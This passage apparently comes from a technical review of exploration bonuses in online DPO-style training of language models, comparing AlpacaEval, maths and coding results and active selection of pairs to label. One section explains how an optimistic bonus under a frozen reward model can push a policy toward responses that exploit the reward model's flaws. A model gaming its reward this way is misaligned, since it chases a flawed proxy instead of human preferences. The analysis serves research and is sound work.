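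It is unclear how much this uncertainty matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues scale $b$ to about 0.02 for a typical pair and add it inside a sigmoid. Since $b$ doesn't depend on the policy being trained, it affects the update only through the slope of the sigmoid, and a shift of 0.02 changes that slope by at most about 2%. Their theoretical results are also weaker than they seem. They include a special regret bound for data that vary in every direction, but because the feature vectors have a length of at most 1, this bound improves on the general one by at most logarithmic factors.

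### Measured gains over online DPO

Most of these methods have AlpacaEval results from similar experiments. Each experiment below starts from a supervised version of Llama-3-8B and compares three rounds of training with and without the bonus. A reward model or preference model replaced human labelers in every experiment.

| Method | Labeller | Online DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Preference model from Dong and colleagues | 27.3 | 29.4 |
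| XPO (Chen and colleagues) | GRM-Llama3-8B | 36.1 | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | GRM-Llama3-8B | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| GEB, three versions | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 25.7 | 28.3, 26.1 and 24.9 |
| DEPO (Zhang and colleagues) | GRM-Llama3-8B | 36.1 | 41.6 |

Most of the gains are between two and five points, and one version of GEB did slightly worse than plain DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move chat scores by three or four points, which is more than XPO's gain in either test. Zhang and colleagues report a much smaller spread for DEPO, about 0.6 points. The ranking of methods also varies. In the GEB paper's tests on held-out prompts, XPO did slightly worse than plain DPO with Llama-3 and slightly better with a Mistral model.

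Drawing more responses per prompt may help as much as an exploration bonus. Xie and colleagues also tested the final model of Dong and colleagues, who used no bonus but drew eight responses per prompt and paired the best with the worst. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 29.4 and 27.2 for XPO, which drew two responses per prompt.

When the training labeller judged responses to held-out prompts, SE-POPO raised the win rate over the starting model only from 72.4% to 73.3%, and DEPO raised it from 72.5% to 74.1%. The bonuses are meant to find responses that the labeller prefers, so they should help most on this measure. Part of the larger AlpacaEval gains may therefore come from side effects of the bonus. For example, SE-POPO's responses were about 4% longer than DPO's, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus, although AlpacaEval corrects for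 length.

The clearest gain came from an experiment that deliberately made good responses rare. The GEB paper started with 17,000 maths problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two tries, leaving 12,000. A program checked the answers. After training on the remaining problems, plain DPO solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench problems within 16 tries, while the three versions of GEB solved between 64.6% and 65.8%. On AIME 2025, DPO scored 23.2% and the GEB versions scored between 28.2% and 29.5%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is fewer than two problems.

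DEPO also did well when the labels came from running code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, it solved 62.5% of easy and 18.8% of medium problems on LiveCodeBench, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for DPO. On hard problems it gained only one point.

### Optimism with a frozen reward model

The guarantees for these methods assume that the labels follow the true reward. If a frozen reward model provides the labels, the guarantees cover only how well the policy scores under that model, because its labels add no new information about human preferences.

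Suppose the reference policy produces each of two unusual responses once in 10,000 samples. The reward model scores both at 3, but only the first has a true reward of 3. The second exploits a flaw in the reward model and has a true reward of −1. Ordinary sampling will rarely find either. If an exploration bonus raises the probability of each to 1%, each has a 47% chance of appearing in a batch of 64 samples.

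If people label the samples, the exploit loses its comparisons and the policy moves to the excellent response. With the frozen reward model, both responses win and the policy eventually produces them equally often, for an average true reward of 1. With nine such exploits for every excellent response, the average would be −0.6, worse than an ordinary response with a reward of 0.

The danger is greater if the bonus comes from the reward model's own uncertainty. Without new labels, that uncertainty never shrinks, so the policy keeps moving towards the responses that the reward model scores least reliably. A pessimistic score steers the policy away from these responses, including any excellent ones. Whether uncertainty should raise or lower a response's score therefore depends on whether someone will label that response. A program that checks maths answers or runs code is a safer source of labels,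 because it can label new responses correctly without being updated.

### Choosing which responses to label

When people do provide new labels, the developer has to decide which responses they should compare. Asghari and colleagues choose the pairs on which their reward model is most uncertain. Their policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulates people's choices between responses.

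To estimate uncertainty, they attach 100 small networks to the reward model, which adds less than 5% to its parameters. Each network's output is the sum of a fixed random function and a trainable part. Training makes the outputs similar for responses like those already labelled. On unfamiliar responses, the outputs still differ because the random functions differ.

For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each network predicts the chance that one response beats the other, and the simulated labeller labels the pair whose predictions vary most across the networks. If three networks all predict 50%, the outcome is uncertain but the variance is zero, and a label would do little to improve the reward model. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, a label shows which is closest to the truth. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water,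 the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a baseline that used 200,000. The choice of pairs explains only part of this tenfold reduction, because the baseline's labels were fixed and covered only the starting policy's responses. Collecting new labels during training on randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the baseline. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier active exploration methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. In 2024, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, by an overlapping group, used uncertainty to choose pairs, but it improved only the reward model and left the policy unchanged.

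Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with the baseline. This projection extends the baseline's fitted curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels they tested. The simulated labeller also follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and later judges the results, which probably makes it easier to learn from than people who disagree with one another.

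This method reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't solve the problem of rare responses. It chooses among 16 ordinary samples, and the policy samples each token from its five most likely options, which makes unusual responses even rarer. The method also uses extra computation to reduce labeling, since each round generates 2,048 responses but labels only 64 pairs. This is worthwhile when people provide the labels, but much less so when a reward model can score every response with little computation.
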